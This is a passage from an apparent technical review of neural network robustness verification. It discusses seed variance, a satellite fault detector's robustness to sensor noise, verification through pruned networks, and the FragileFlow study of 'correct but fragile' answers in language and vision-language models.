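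The standard deviation on this dataset ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared the spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, smaller than the highest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

This is a good reason to report several seeds, but the comparison doesn't show that the published gains are noise. Le and Cao's networks were trained conventionally, whereas much of the research they surveyed concerns networks designed or trained for certification, whose results may vary less from seed to seed. Le and Cao also used the highest standard deviation they found, which occurred at perturbation sizes where many images can only just be verified.

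Choosing the best seed is not a reliable solution. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, but on the Martian images it fell as low as 31.1%. The networks' results on the Martian images typically differed by about 6 points, or three images out of 50, so a little chance variation could reorder them and lower the correlation.

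### Satellite faults and pruned networks

Longuet and colleagues tested their satellite fault detector against disturbances that engineers expect in orbit. Its two neural networks, which detect fault types C and D, tolerated slow drift in the sensor readings well. For most classes, removing between 0.1% and 50% of the readings also made little difference. The networks were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian noise, and least robust to Poisson noise. Scaling all the readings by more than 2% often changed the output, but mostly by changing the urgency level. The networks were quite robust to scaling when only the presence or absence of a fault counted.

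The study's robustness rates cover only correctly classified series, so accuracy is needed to interpret them. The complete detector recognised every type C fault at the lowest and highest urgency levels, but only 79.7% of type D faults at the middle level. Even if all the correct classifications in that type D group were stable, only 79.7% of the group would be robust.

For the network that detects fault C, Longuet and colleagues also proved that certain simple conditions on a histogram guarantee its class. The network assigns the lowest urgency level to any histogram in which no bin exceeds the largest value seen in that bin for this class and the sum of each bin's value times its position lies between 1.32 and 1.83. This holds whether or not the histogram appears in the data.

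These conditions left out 30 (11%) of the known histograms of that class. A similar set for "no fault C" left out four (1.3%), and the set for the highest urgency level left out none. Longuet and colleagues found no conditions that worked for the middle level or for any class of fault D. A histogram near the edge of one of these regions may still be fragile, because a small change can move it outside.

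Pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, offers a way to verify a network through a smaller copy of itself. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a rule for transferring the result. Suppose that no score of the pruned network differs from the original's by more than τ anywhere in the perturbation set. The margins then differ by at most 2τ, which leads to three cases:

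- If the pruned network's smallest margin is above 2τ, the original network is robust at that input.
- If it is −2τ or lower, the original is not robust there.
- If it lies in between, the result for the pruned network doesn't settle the question.

With τ = 0.2, a smallest margin of 0.5 in the pruned network guarantees a margin of at least 0.1 in the original, but a smallest margin of 0.3 does not guarantee a positive one. The limit τ has to hold at every point in the set, so it needs a separate proof, and the largest difference observed on some test images is not enough.

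### Language and vision-language models

Researchers also look for "correct but fragile" answers in much larger models, but they rely on testing to find them. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three language models on multiple-choice questions altered with typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. They also studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, using a projected gradient attack that could change each colour value by up to 1/255.

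They call an answer correct but fragile when the right option leads by less than a chosen buffer γ. This differs from fragility in the four-way scheme, which requires a perturbation that changes the answer. The size of the lead alone does not determine whether an allowed perturbation can do that.

Their training method penalises the probability that a model gives to wrong options, with the weight

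1 / (1 + e^((margin − γ)/κ)),

where κ sets how gradually the weight changes. The weight is close to 1 for a clearly wrong answer, exactly ½ when the margin equals γ, and close to 0 when the right option has a comfortable lead. Li and colleagues average the weighted probabilities for each correct option and call the largest average the "vulnerable" worst-option risk. The name has no connection with vulnerable inputs, which are stable errors.

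γ is set at the 25th percentile of the margins on a set of altered questions. But the smallest language model answers only about half of the unaltered questions correctly, so well over a quarter of its margins are probably negative. Taken literally, the rule would then make γ negative, and the buffer would contain no correct answers. The gradual weight still gives correct answers with narrow margins some influence, but most of the measured risk would come from wrong answers.

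For CLIP, the published accuracies allow a conversion into categories. These are the results after adversarial training, without the new penalty:

| Test images | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Proved fragile | Undecided | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | 67.57% | 22.66% | 44.91% | 22.66% | 32.43% |
| Pets (OxfordPets) | 89.52% | 20.34% | 69.18% | 20.34% | 10.48% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 95.04% | 64.60% | 30.44% | 64.60% | 4.96% |

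The fragile shares are lower limits, and nothing in these experiments proves any image robust.

The new penalty barely changes these counts. When Li and colleagues applied it both in the attack and in the model's update, the fragile shares became 45.10%, 69.00% and 30.15%. None changed by more than 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The penalty did reduce the risk measure it targets, for example from 63.53 to 61.53 on the pet images, so that measure can evidently fall without many more images withstanding an attack.

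The language models did somewhat better. The risk measure fell in all 18 comparisons, and accuracy on altered questions for the worst-performing option rose in 16 of them. Many of those gains were smaller than the spread across the three training runs. The fragile share can't be calculated because the published figures include clean accuracy for all questions but accuracy on altered questions only for the worst-performing option.

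*FragileFlow* also contains a mathematical bound on the risk, but it applies to an average over the whole population of altered inputs and doesn't certify any single answer. It is also loose. With four options and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is at least

2 × √(170 / n),

where n is the number of examples for the rarest correct option. The risk can never exceed 1, so the bound carries no information unless n is above about 680.

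Formal proofs have reached large networks only where the design keeps the computation manageable. LipNeXt, a 2026 method by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, extends Lipschitz-based certificates to billion-parameter models, the largest scale named in the research that Le and Cao survey. General-purpose complete verifiers work on far smaller networks. Le and Cao chose a four-layer network and images of 28 × 28 pixels to keep verification manageable, and the Airbus runway network had about 8,000 ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues note that even on networks complete verifiers can process, the hardest queries often can't be settled with a reasonable amount of computation. The largest language model in the *FragileFlow* experiments has seven billion parameters, and its answers come with no certificate of either kind.
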